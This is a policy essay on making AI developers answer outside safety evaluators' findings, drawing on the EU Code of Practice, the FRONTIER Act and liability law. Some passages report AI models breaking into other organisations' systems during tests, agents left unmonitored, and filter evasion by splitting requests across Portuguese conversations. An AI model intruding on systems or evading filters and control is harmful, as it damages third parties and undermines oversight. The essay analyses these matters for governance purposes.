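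The public may see even less. Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A published summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. It need not give the reasons for proceeding or the evaluators' part in the decision, so a reader could learn that the developer considers its filters strong without learning that an evaluator disagreed.

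Two of the Code's recitals mention people outside the industry. Signatories recognise that they should take into account "stakeholders likely to be affected by the model", and that it is important to engage both lay and expert representatives of civil society "in understanding the model effects". Such people seem to matter here mainly as sources of information, and the recitals do not entitle them to an explanation.

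The drafters' choice has a decent defence. A confidential report can be franker than a public one, and the AI Office can do more with it than a newspaper could, since the Office can demand further information, seek fines and, in serious cases, restrict the model. This defence addresses the first ground as long as the Office has enough staff who can tell a good technical reason from a bad one, but it hardly addresses the second.

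### Legal status and enforcement since August 2026

Signing the Code is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding law. Developers may show compliance with the Act in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Microsoft signed despite its objections during the drafting.

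The Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring and independent external evaluations, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. A company that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

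Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Commission had asked how companies use external experts to test their models. She called the use of such experts an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In 2025, Microsoft had read the Act as imposing no such obligation. Virkkunen's remark doesn't settle the law, but if the Commission adopts her reading, companies that never signed the Code will need outside testers too.

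The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in the summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. On 6 November the Office sent further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

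The companies replied on 24 November. Bloomberg expected formal investigations to open in December or January, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission had confirmed only that it was examining the replies, and had not penalised anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, partly because it exempts some pre-release research.

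So far, the Commission has mainly asked questions. Its question about corrected practices is close to what supporters of this view want, except that the companies must give their answer to the Commission rather than to the organisations their models broke into. A deployer that can't resolve a concern with a developer can now also turn to the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on these models. A well-supported complaint can give the office grounds for an inquiry.

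### A procedure for answering embedded assessors

Charnock and colleagues go further than the Code on publication, but their proposal is voluntary and narrower. It covers how developers use AI inside their own companies, not the terms on which they release it. The procedure for responding to findings would transfer fairly easily to release terms.

Supporters of this view start from a gap in METR's pilot at Anthropic. One of the bugs METR reported had left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report doesn't describe any formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

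Under the proposal, assessors would give their findings to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, who would be formally accountable for reviewing them and overseeing the response. Concerns would then be less likely to stay within the team whose work is being criticised. This employee might still have reasons to play down a finding, or lack the authority to approve an expensive response. Serious or unresolved concerns would therefore go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

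In grave cases, if these routes had failed, the assessor could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would set the threshold in advance, perhaps at likely lawbreaking or an imminent threat to safety. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a later step, not a starting recommendation, because developers might refuse to host assessors who could report them to the authorities.

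The assessor would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The developer would publish a response listing the recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan and timeline for each, and explaining why it declined the others. It would then publish progress reports. Because the assessor would keep a public list of outstanding recommendations, the developer couldn't hide one by leaving it out of its response.

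The developer could remove sensitive information from the assessor's report, but not a finding just because it was unflattering. The assessor would state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Existing agreements let developers remove more. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

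Charnock and colleagues deliberately leave open how serious a concern must be to reach the board, and assessors who come for a few weeks may not learn whether the developer fixed anything until their next visit. Their example of a suitable senior employee is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who already shares the final decision on risk assessments there. The person answering a criticism could therefore be the person who made the decision. This helps accountability, since nobody else can explain the decision as well, but it's a poor way to get an impartial review.

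### One finding, answered in full

An invented case shows what a complete answer might involve. A developer plans to release a model that can write computer code and run it without help. Four weeks before launch, an outside laboratory reports a flaw in the filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. When a user splits a request across several conversations in Portuguese, the filter misses 12 of 40 attempts, compared with 1 of 40 in English. The laboratory recommends fixing the filter, limiting the code-running feature to vetted customers until a retest, and postponing the whole release by a month.

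The developer first has to decide whether the finding is serious enough to need an answer, using a rule it wrote before the finding arrived. The Code's test for updating a Model Report would adapt well. A finding would count as serious if, supposing it were true, one of the developer's stated reasons for thinking the release safe would fail. The finding here qualifies because the case for release depends on the filter, while a complaint that the model writes clumsy Portuguese would not. Without the words "supposing it were true", the developer could dismiss a finding as unlikely before anyone had looked into it.

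The deadline depends on when the finding arrives. If it arrives before launch, the developer should answer before launch, while the answer can still affect the first deployment conditions. For a model already released, 30 business days seems reasonable. That is normally the longest a signatory of the Code can delay evaluators of a released model from publishing, so the finding and the answer could appear together.

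An executive responsible for monitoring risk signs the answer. Under Measure 8.1 of the Code, a developer that wants to be presumed compliant gives this job to someone who doesn't also run research or product development, so the person signing has no launch target to meet. The details are still unsettled enough that the European Commission published a report on them in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a checklist for Measure 8.1. If the head of product objects to the draft answer, the disagreement goes to the board.

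The developer's staff repeat the 40 attempts on the launch version, and the filter misses 11. They find that it examines each conversation separately and that its training examples were nearly all in English. The executive then signs this response:

| Recommendation | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the filter | Accepted. A new filter will cover 24 languages and compare a user's recent conversations | Our staff repeated the test and the filter missed 11 of 40 attempts |
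| Limit code-running to vetted customers until a retest | Accepted | A miss does most damage where the model can carry out the attack itself |
| Postpone the whole release by a month | Declined | With code-running and filters off, the new model completed 9 of 50 attack tasks, the same number as the model we already sell |

The response also sets the condition for lifting the limit on running code, which will stay until the laboratory finds no more than 2 misses in 40 attempts.

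The laboratory and the AI Office receive everything. The public version appears on launch day with the system card and leaves out the wording of the attempts. In it, the laboratory confirms that the omission doesn't affect its conclusions and says it still thinks a delay would have been wiser, because 50 tasks is a small sample.

Two weeks after launch, the laboratory retests the filter with the original 40 attempts and 40 new ones, to check whether the developer has fixed only the examples it had seen. The filter misses 1 of the originals but 6 of the new ones. The developer publishes an update admitting that the fix was too narrow, keeps code-running restricted and tries again. A month later, the filter misses 1 of a fresh set of 40, and the developer opens the feature to everyone. The laboratory did not get the delay it wanted, but anyone who wants to argue that the developer was wrong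 to refuse it can start from the comparison of the two models.

### Box-ticking, disclosure and delay

One objection is that companies will thank the evaluator and carry on as before, and some surely will. The remedy is to require reasons that others could show to be false. For example, another laboratory could check a claim that both models completed 9 of 50 tasks, but not a claim that a company "considered the finding carefully". Requiring a separate answer to each recommendation also makes gaps easy to see.

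This doesn't fully answer the objection. On this view, a developer may launch even if its published reason is specific, well written and wrong. It can also avoid awkward findings by choosing lenient evaluators or giving them narrow questions. The Code's requirement to explain the choice of evaluator helps a little. Anyone who thinks a bad reason should stop a dangerous release would have to support a stronger duty.

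Once a developer has fixed a fault, leaving the attack method out of its published answer is mostly enough to avoid helping attackers. Before then, even saying that a filter performs badly in some languages would show an attacker where to start. In that case, the developer could answer confidentially at first, restrict the affected feature, and publish once it had fixed the fault or a set period had passed. Without a time limit, companies would be tempted to call every embarrassing finding a security matter.

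Redaction does less to reduce legal exposure. Charnock and colleagues warn that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a developer shares them with an assessor. Fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to fix the fault before it publishes its answer, which is welcome, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to make every answer as bland as possible.

Developers are likely to object most to the delay, but the volume of findings is a bigger problem. Writing an answer needn't take long once somebody has investigated the finding, and in an emergency the developer can write it after the fix. But outsiders can now use AI to produce thousands of reports, and an executive who had to sign a reply to each would have little time for anything else. Grouping duplicates would help, but the main way to limit the volume is to require answers only to findings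 above a threshold of seriousness. If the developer sets the threshold too high, the duty to answer covers almost nothing, so it should publish the rule and let its board or the regulator see a sample of the findings it screened out.

If a serious finding arrives two days before launch, the developer would have to answer in a hurry, release to fewer people at first, or wait. Any of these could be expensive, but the developer can do a lot to prevent this situation because it decides when evaluators get the model. If it gives them the 20 business days that the Code's drafters suggest, most serious findings should arrive while there is still time to deal with them.

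## The view that some outside findings should bind developers

In the invented case of the Portuguese filter, the laboratory asked for a month's delay, and the developer declined and published its reasons. Suppose those reasons were wrong, and two weeks after launch somebody used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The published reasons would help a court decide who was to blame, but they wouldn't have protected the patients, who had never used the model. People who want some outside findings to be binding have cases like this in mind.

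Supporters of this view start from the principle that nobody should judge their own case. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company is sued, even if she is honest, because nobody can be sure how the shares affect her judgement. A developer deciding whether a warning justifies a delay is in a similar position. It loses sales if it waits, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it wrongly goes ahead. The principle has most force where the harm falls on strangers who cannot opt out, as in an epidemic or an attack on the power grid. A parent who reads about a faulty chatbot can at least take it away from a child.

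This view can make sense even if outsiders are right less often than the developer. If a month's delay would cost $500 million in total, and a wrongful release would do $50 billion of damage, a delay is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that damage. An evaluator whose alarms were false nine times out of ten could still be worth obeying. The same evaluator would not be worth obeying if the risk were a chatbot giving wrong refunds, because the delays would cost more than the errors they prevented.

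The sum also holds only if the delay prevents the harm, and it may not if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model the next week. That is a reason to bind all the leading developers at once, which Anthropic says it would prefer.

A defender of discretion could reply that this takes the decision from a party with a stake in it and gives it to one that knows too little. Courts have the same problem, and they deal with it by making the parties disclose and explain their evidence. The objection still has some force if the outside body has poor access or too few people who understand what they are shown.

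### Keeping a promise and being safe enough

A developer's safety framework might promise that two biologists will spend a day testing each new model. Even if an auditor confirms that they did, the model might still help someone grow a dangerous virus, because a day was too short. Another developer might break its framework by finishing a test three days late, as Anthropic once did, and still release a safe model.

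A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own policy. Auditors need records, interviews and a clear policy to compare them with. To judge whether the policy and the safeguards are adequate, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. That judgement is much harder, and it's the one that matters for the hospital. A law can require compliance audits without letting any outsider question the decision to release.

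### Four ways to make a finding bind

| Design | Who decides | On what standard | How the developer can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifier | A private organisation that the developer hires and the government licenses | Whether the risk is acceptable, as the law defines it | To the licensing agency, then to a court |
| Mandatory auditor | An independent firm that the law obliges the developer to hire | Whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | By replying to the report and contesting any penalty in court |
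| Regulator with power to restrict the market | A minister or public agency | A level of danger set in the law | At a hearing before the agency, then in court |
| Contractual hold | The evaluator first, then an arbitrator | A test result that both sides agreed in advance | To the arbitrator |

The table shows a plausible version of each design, but actual bills vary. A private verifier can stop a release only if the law makes its approval a condition of selling the model. Otherwise, the developer may proceed despite a bad report. The mandatory auditor is weaker still, since a dangerous model can pass an audit. Its findings bind the developer mainly when a state can sue over the broken promises it uncovers.

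A regulator can restrict a company that never agreed to outside testing. It can also consider things a verifier would struggle to weigh, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse the model. But a minister may be slow, or may have political reasons to favour or punish a company.

A contract can impose a hold without legislation. In the Portuguese case, the contract could have kept the code-running feature off whenever the filter missed more than 2 of 40 attempts, and a technically trained arbitrator could have ruled within ten days on whether the test was sound. The developer would have accepted that limit before knowing which result would go against its interests. It could also have refused to sign, or insisted on a limit of 20. If the developer launched in breach of the contract, the laboratory would need a court willing to order a halt, because the laboratory's own financial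 loss would be close to zero. The procedure that Charnock and colleagues propose does not include a hold, since assessors can only escalate a concern.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, is the most detailed American attempt to combine these designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a June draft in which one licensed organisation would have checked both compliance and adequacy, as Trahan's office explains in *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

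The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates checking whether developers follow their safety frameworks from judging whether their safeguards are adequate. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it did. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, puts the number of very large developers at roughly five.

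A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it will test, what expertise its staff have and how it will prescribe corrections. The Act doesn't specify the tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of verification, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers would improve their methods.

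Verifiers would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its precautions are good enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The cases of the charity's chatbot and the rejected tenant would fall outside this definition.

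This standard would be hard for a verifier to apply. Suppose an attack that used the model would kill 10,000 people. If the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, which the benefits of faster medical research might outweigh. If the chance is 1 in 50, the toll is 200. A verifier would have to choose between such estimates largely by judgement, and would also have to forecast the benefits, which is not a red-teamer's speciality. The standard also lets benefits to users offset risks to strangers. Anyone who supports binding review because those strangers never agreed to the risk has reason to object to that.

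### What happens after a bad report

Suppose a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's cyber filter is inadequate and recommends a better one. The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time. By 15 March the developer must describe in writing what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommendation. Within a week of that response, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether it is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The public therefore sees the criticism, but the Act doesn't require the developer to publish the verifier's opinion of its response.

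This procedure does not expressly require the developer to install the better filter. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give the verifier access or file the required reports, and for misleading the government about its response. But if it truthfully reports that it will do very little, it seems to have complied. The bill also provides no appeal against the verifier's report, though this is less unfair because the report does not restrict anything by itself.

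Two provisions might close part of the gap. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and developers must follow their frameworks. A bad filter could therefore be a violation if the developer's framework promised a good one. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a list of rules about verifiers and may apply only to them.

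The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then considers an order but doesn't have to issue one. An order can be narrow, for example by blocking unvetted users from one feature and leaving the rest of the model available.

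The appeal process is fairly generous to developers, at least inside the department. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The company can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

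A finding under the FRONTIER Act would therefore bind developers only in an emergency, and only if a politician agreed with it. In ordinary cases, developers would only have to answer the finding, and a licensed expert would assess their answer. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

### Its position in Congress

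The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take over in January. Unless the present Congress passes the bill before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

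The rewrite matters for binding review because the bill, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in third-party auditing and verification, including any approval required before release. States could therefore not make an outside finding binding, and the federal government could do so only in emergencies. Trahan's outline, released on 19 November, would let stronger state laws survive, though she had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

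### State laws and other federal bills

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have an auditor check their compliance every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists it, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among the laws that the original FRONTIER Act targeted.

The RAISE Act was stronger when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. It forbade large developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, and the state's attorney general could have challenged their judgement in court. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the amended law mostly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents.

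California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let private bodies designated by the state certify models against the bodies' own approved plans. A certified developer would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that failed could still have released its model, but without the defence. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. It would also have created a public channel for complaints about auditors' misconduct, but it gave auditors no power over releases.

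Two other bills in Congress come closer to a real veto. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That deadline is a sensible protection against an endless review if the agency has enough staff to meet it.

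The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

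### The European Commission's powers

The EU already has a regulator that can restrict a model. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The request is effectively binding, because ignoring it can bring the same fine as ignoring a request for information.

The Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can start the process by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If that evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can call for safeguards.

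The panel can't restrict anything, and the Commission may decide not to act on an alert. But the danger needn't be imminent, so the Commission can act earlier than the American Secretary of Commerce could. It may first open a structured dialogue and accept the developer's own commitments, which it can make binding. The developer has a right to be heard before the Commission decides and can sue in the EU's courts afterward, although suing doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

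### Who wants binding review

OpenAI's support for audits is easy to mistake for support for a veto. On 15 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including compulsory third-party audits. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is a real change from "when available and feasible". But under the Act a company can receive a damning assessment and keep selling the model, so backing the audits doesn't commit OpenAI to letting anyone stop a release.

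Support for audits extends well beyond OpenAI. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute that studies AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

Fewer people have asked for a power to halt releases. Gottheimer and Lieu want one, and so does Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders whose plan Lau and colleagues describe. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers volunteer their models for government testing and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk notes. In 2025, Microsoft opposed even a requirement for outside assessment.

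Much of the public argument has instead been about limits on state law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the bill a mixed welcome in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Its president, Brad Carson, had called the June draft's limits on state law a "generational mistake", according to ArcaMax. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wants one consistent national standard. Neither man's position settles whether an evaluator should be able to stop a launch.

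### False alarms, scarce verifiers and divided blame

When an outside finding is binding, a tester's mistake delays both the developer and its users. If a laboratory mislabels its results and the hold lasts two months, the developer loses revenue and users go without the model's benefits. Supporters of binding findings can limit the damage by restricting only the affected feature, having a second laboratory repeat the test, and making the hold expire unless somebody renews it. They can also reserve binding force for harms so large that preventing one would justify many false alarms. Even for those harms, I doubt that a single unreplicated test could justify more than a short hold.

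The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers reasons to be strict and reasons to be lenient. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it passed turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The bill contains no penalty for excessive caution, so a verifier can protect itself by recommending more fixes. But the developer chooses the verifier and can presumably replace a strict one with a lenient one.

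That choice is probably the design's weakest point, given the record of auditors whose clients pay them. The bill tries to address this by setting conflict-of-interest rules, having reports go directly to the government, and letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check a suspicious result. The threat of losing a licence should also discourage leniency, but only if somebody is likely to discover it, and that could take years because disasters are rare. A more direct remedy would be for the regulator to assign verifiers and for developers to pay into a common fund.

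Assigning verifiers would be difficult if hardly any existed. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work and by starting the duty a year after the government licenses the first verifier able to take on a client. But licensing a single verifier with room for one client would set the date for every very large developer, so several companies could be competing for one firm when the duty begins. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report annually on the market, which might give enough warning to change the date.

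Shared decisions can also leave nobody to blame. After a disaster, the developer could blame the verifier that passed the model, and the verifier could blame the agency that approved its methods. The FRONTIER Act makes this worse in one respect, because it protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The protection may be necessary to get anyone to do the job, since one lawsuit over an epidemic would bankrupt a small testing firm.

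The bill gives developers no such immunity, whereas SB 813 as first proposed would have given certified developers a partial defence. A law could go further and state that passing a review never excuses a developer that knew, or should have known, of a danger. The verifier could then stop a release, but the developer would still be responsible for any release the verifier approved.

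## The view that courts should hold developers to what they were told

If a developer stays responsible for its releases even after a verifier has approved them, some verification requirements may be unnecessary. On a fourth view, developers need no special duty to weigh outside evidence, because accident law already penalises a company that ignores a warning. The developer decides for itself, and if someone then suffers the harm that a tester predicted, the victim can show the tester's report to a jury. No agency has to license verifiers or list which catastrophes are covered. A single patient who gets the wrong dose can also sue, even though the harm would be far too small for the FRONTIER Act to cover.

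Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) supply part of the legal argument in *Catastrophic Liability*. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common in an industry, so voluntary standards for managing AI risks may already carry some legal weight. Kierans and colleagues don't think liability is enough by itself and also want developers to document how they manage risks.

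### How a tester's report changes a negligence claim

In the example of the hospital discharge letters, suppose a laboratory tells the developer before launch that 6 in 100 letters with an abbreviated drug name lack the dose. The developer files the report away and releases the model. A patient goes home with a letter that lacks the dose, takes too much of the drug and damages her kidneys. To win a negligence case in an American court, she has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury.

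A company is normally liable only for kinds of harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. The report makes it very hard for the developer to argue that nobody would have guessed that abbreviations mattered. Vaguer warnings are less useful to plaintiffs. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers and at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encouraged in 2026 could cite that letter to show that the company had been warned, but the letter would not help the patient with the kidney damage.

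The report also affects what counts as reasonable care. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Suppose that hospitals send 100,000 of these letters a year, that one missing dose in 1,000 injures somebody, and that an average injury costs $100,000. If the developer believed that the model dropped 1 dose in 10,000, it would expect about $1,000 of harm a year, and a $200,000 fix would look wasteful. At the laboratory's rate of 6 in 100, the expected harm is $600,000 a year, so the fix is worth making. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but a lawyer can make the same argument without it.

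A report can also help the developer. If its staff repeated the test on the launch version and found no missing doses in 1,000 letters, their notes would be good evidence of care, even if the patient was still harmed. Negligence law therefore gives a developer some reason to investigate findings and record its conclusions, although nobody orders it to.

The report does less to prove causation. The patient must show that she would probably not have been injured if the developer had responded reasonably. The developer might reply that a fix would have taken three months but she fell ill two weeks after launch, or that the doctor should have read the letter before signing it. The first reply would be much weaker if the report had recommended an immediate stopgap, such as a warning to doctors.

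Punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim, depend most heavily on what the company knew. In California, carelessness isn't enough. The patient would need clear and convincing evidence of something like a conscious disregard for safety, and an officer, director or senior manager must have taken part in that conduct or approved it. If an executive read the laboratory's report and wrote "ship it anyway," the company would be at serious risk of punitive damages. The risk is much smaller if the report never got past a junior engineer, so the law awkwardly rewards a company when warnings don't reach its management.

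### Expert knowledge and warnings after sale

American product liability law can also hold a company responsible for some warnings that nobody sent it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a worker who had spent decades installing asbestos insulation. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, who keeps up with scientific discoveries and tests the product. By that standard, a university's published finding about missing doses could count against the developer even if none of its staff had read it.

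American courts have not yet settled whether to treat a chatbot as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward, but that was an early ruling by one trial court.

If the laboratory finds the fault after release, the relevant rule is section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary that courts may adopt but don't have to. A seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This requires four things:

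- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

AI developers meet the middle two conditions more easily than most manufacturers. A company that sold ladders in 1998 may not know who owns them now, whereas the developer has an account for every hospital that uses its model and can email them all in an afternoon. If people can download the model and pass it on, the developer's position is closer to the ladder company's.

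Section 10 requires a warning but not a repair. Under section 11, a seller generally has to recall a product only if the government orders it to, but a seller that recalls one voluntarily must do so carefully. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that runs a model on its own servers supplies it anew each day, and so owes the ordinary duty of care each day. This argument seems sensible, but courts have had little chance to consider it.

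### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles whether software is a product by listing it as one. Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes. The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but the EU corrected it in May. The old rules still govern products that were on sale before then.

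A European patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time. The laboratory's report would probably defeat that defence, even if the developer had never opened it. Knowledge from the period in which the manufacturer still controls the product also counts, so a finding that arrives after launch may matter too.

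The patient may not know that any report exists. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

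These rules should make it harder to hide a warning, but they don't protect everyone. The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The tenant whom a landlord rejected over somebody else's debt and a hospital that had to recheck thousands of letters would get nothing under it. The EU abandoned a companion proposal on AI liability in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note, so each country's own law still largely governs claims based on carelessness.

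### Directors who ignore red flags

Shareholders can sometimes sue a company's directors personally for failing to oversee it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered such a claim about Blue Bell Creameries, after listeria in its ice cream killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received positive listeria tests and critical inspection reports, but the board had no system for hearing about food safety and its minutes recorded no discussion of the problem. The court let the case proceed, saying that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring the company's most important risks.

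In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors ignored an obvious red flag after the first crash. The court allowed the claims against the directors to go ahead. Both decisions assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. Both cases later settled, Boeing's for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

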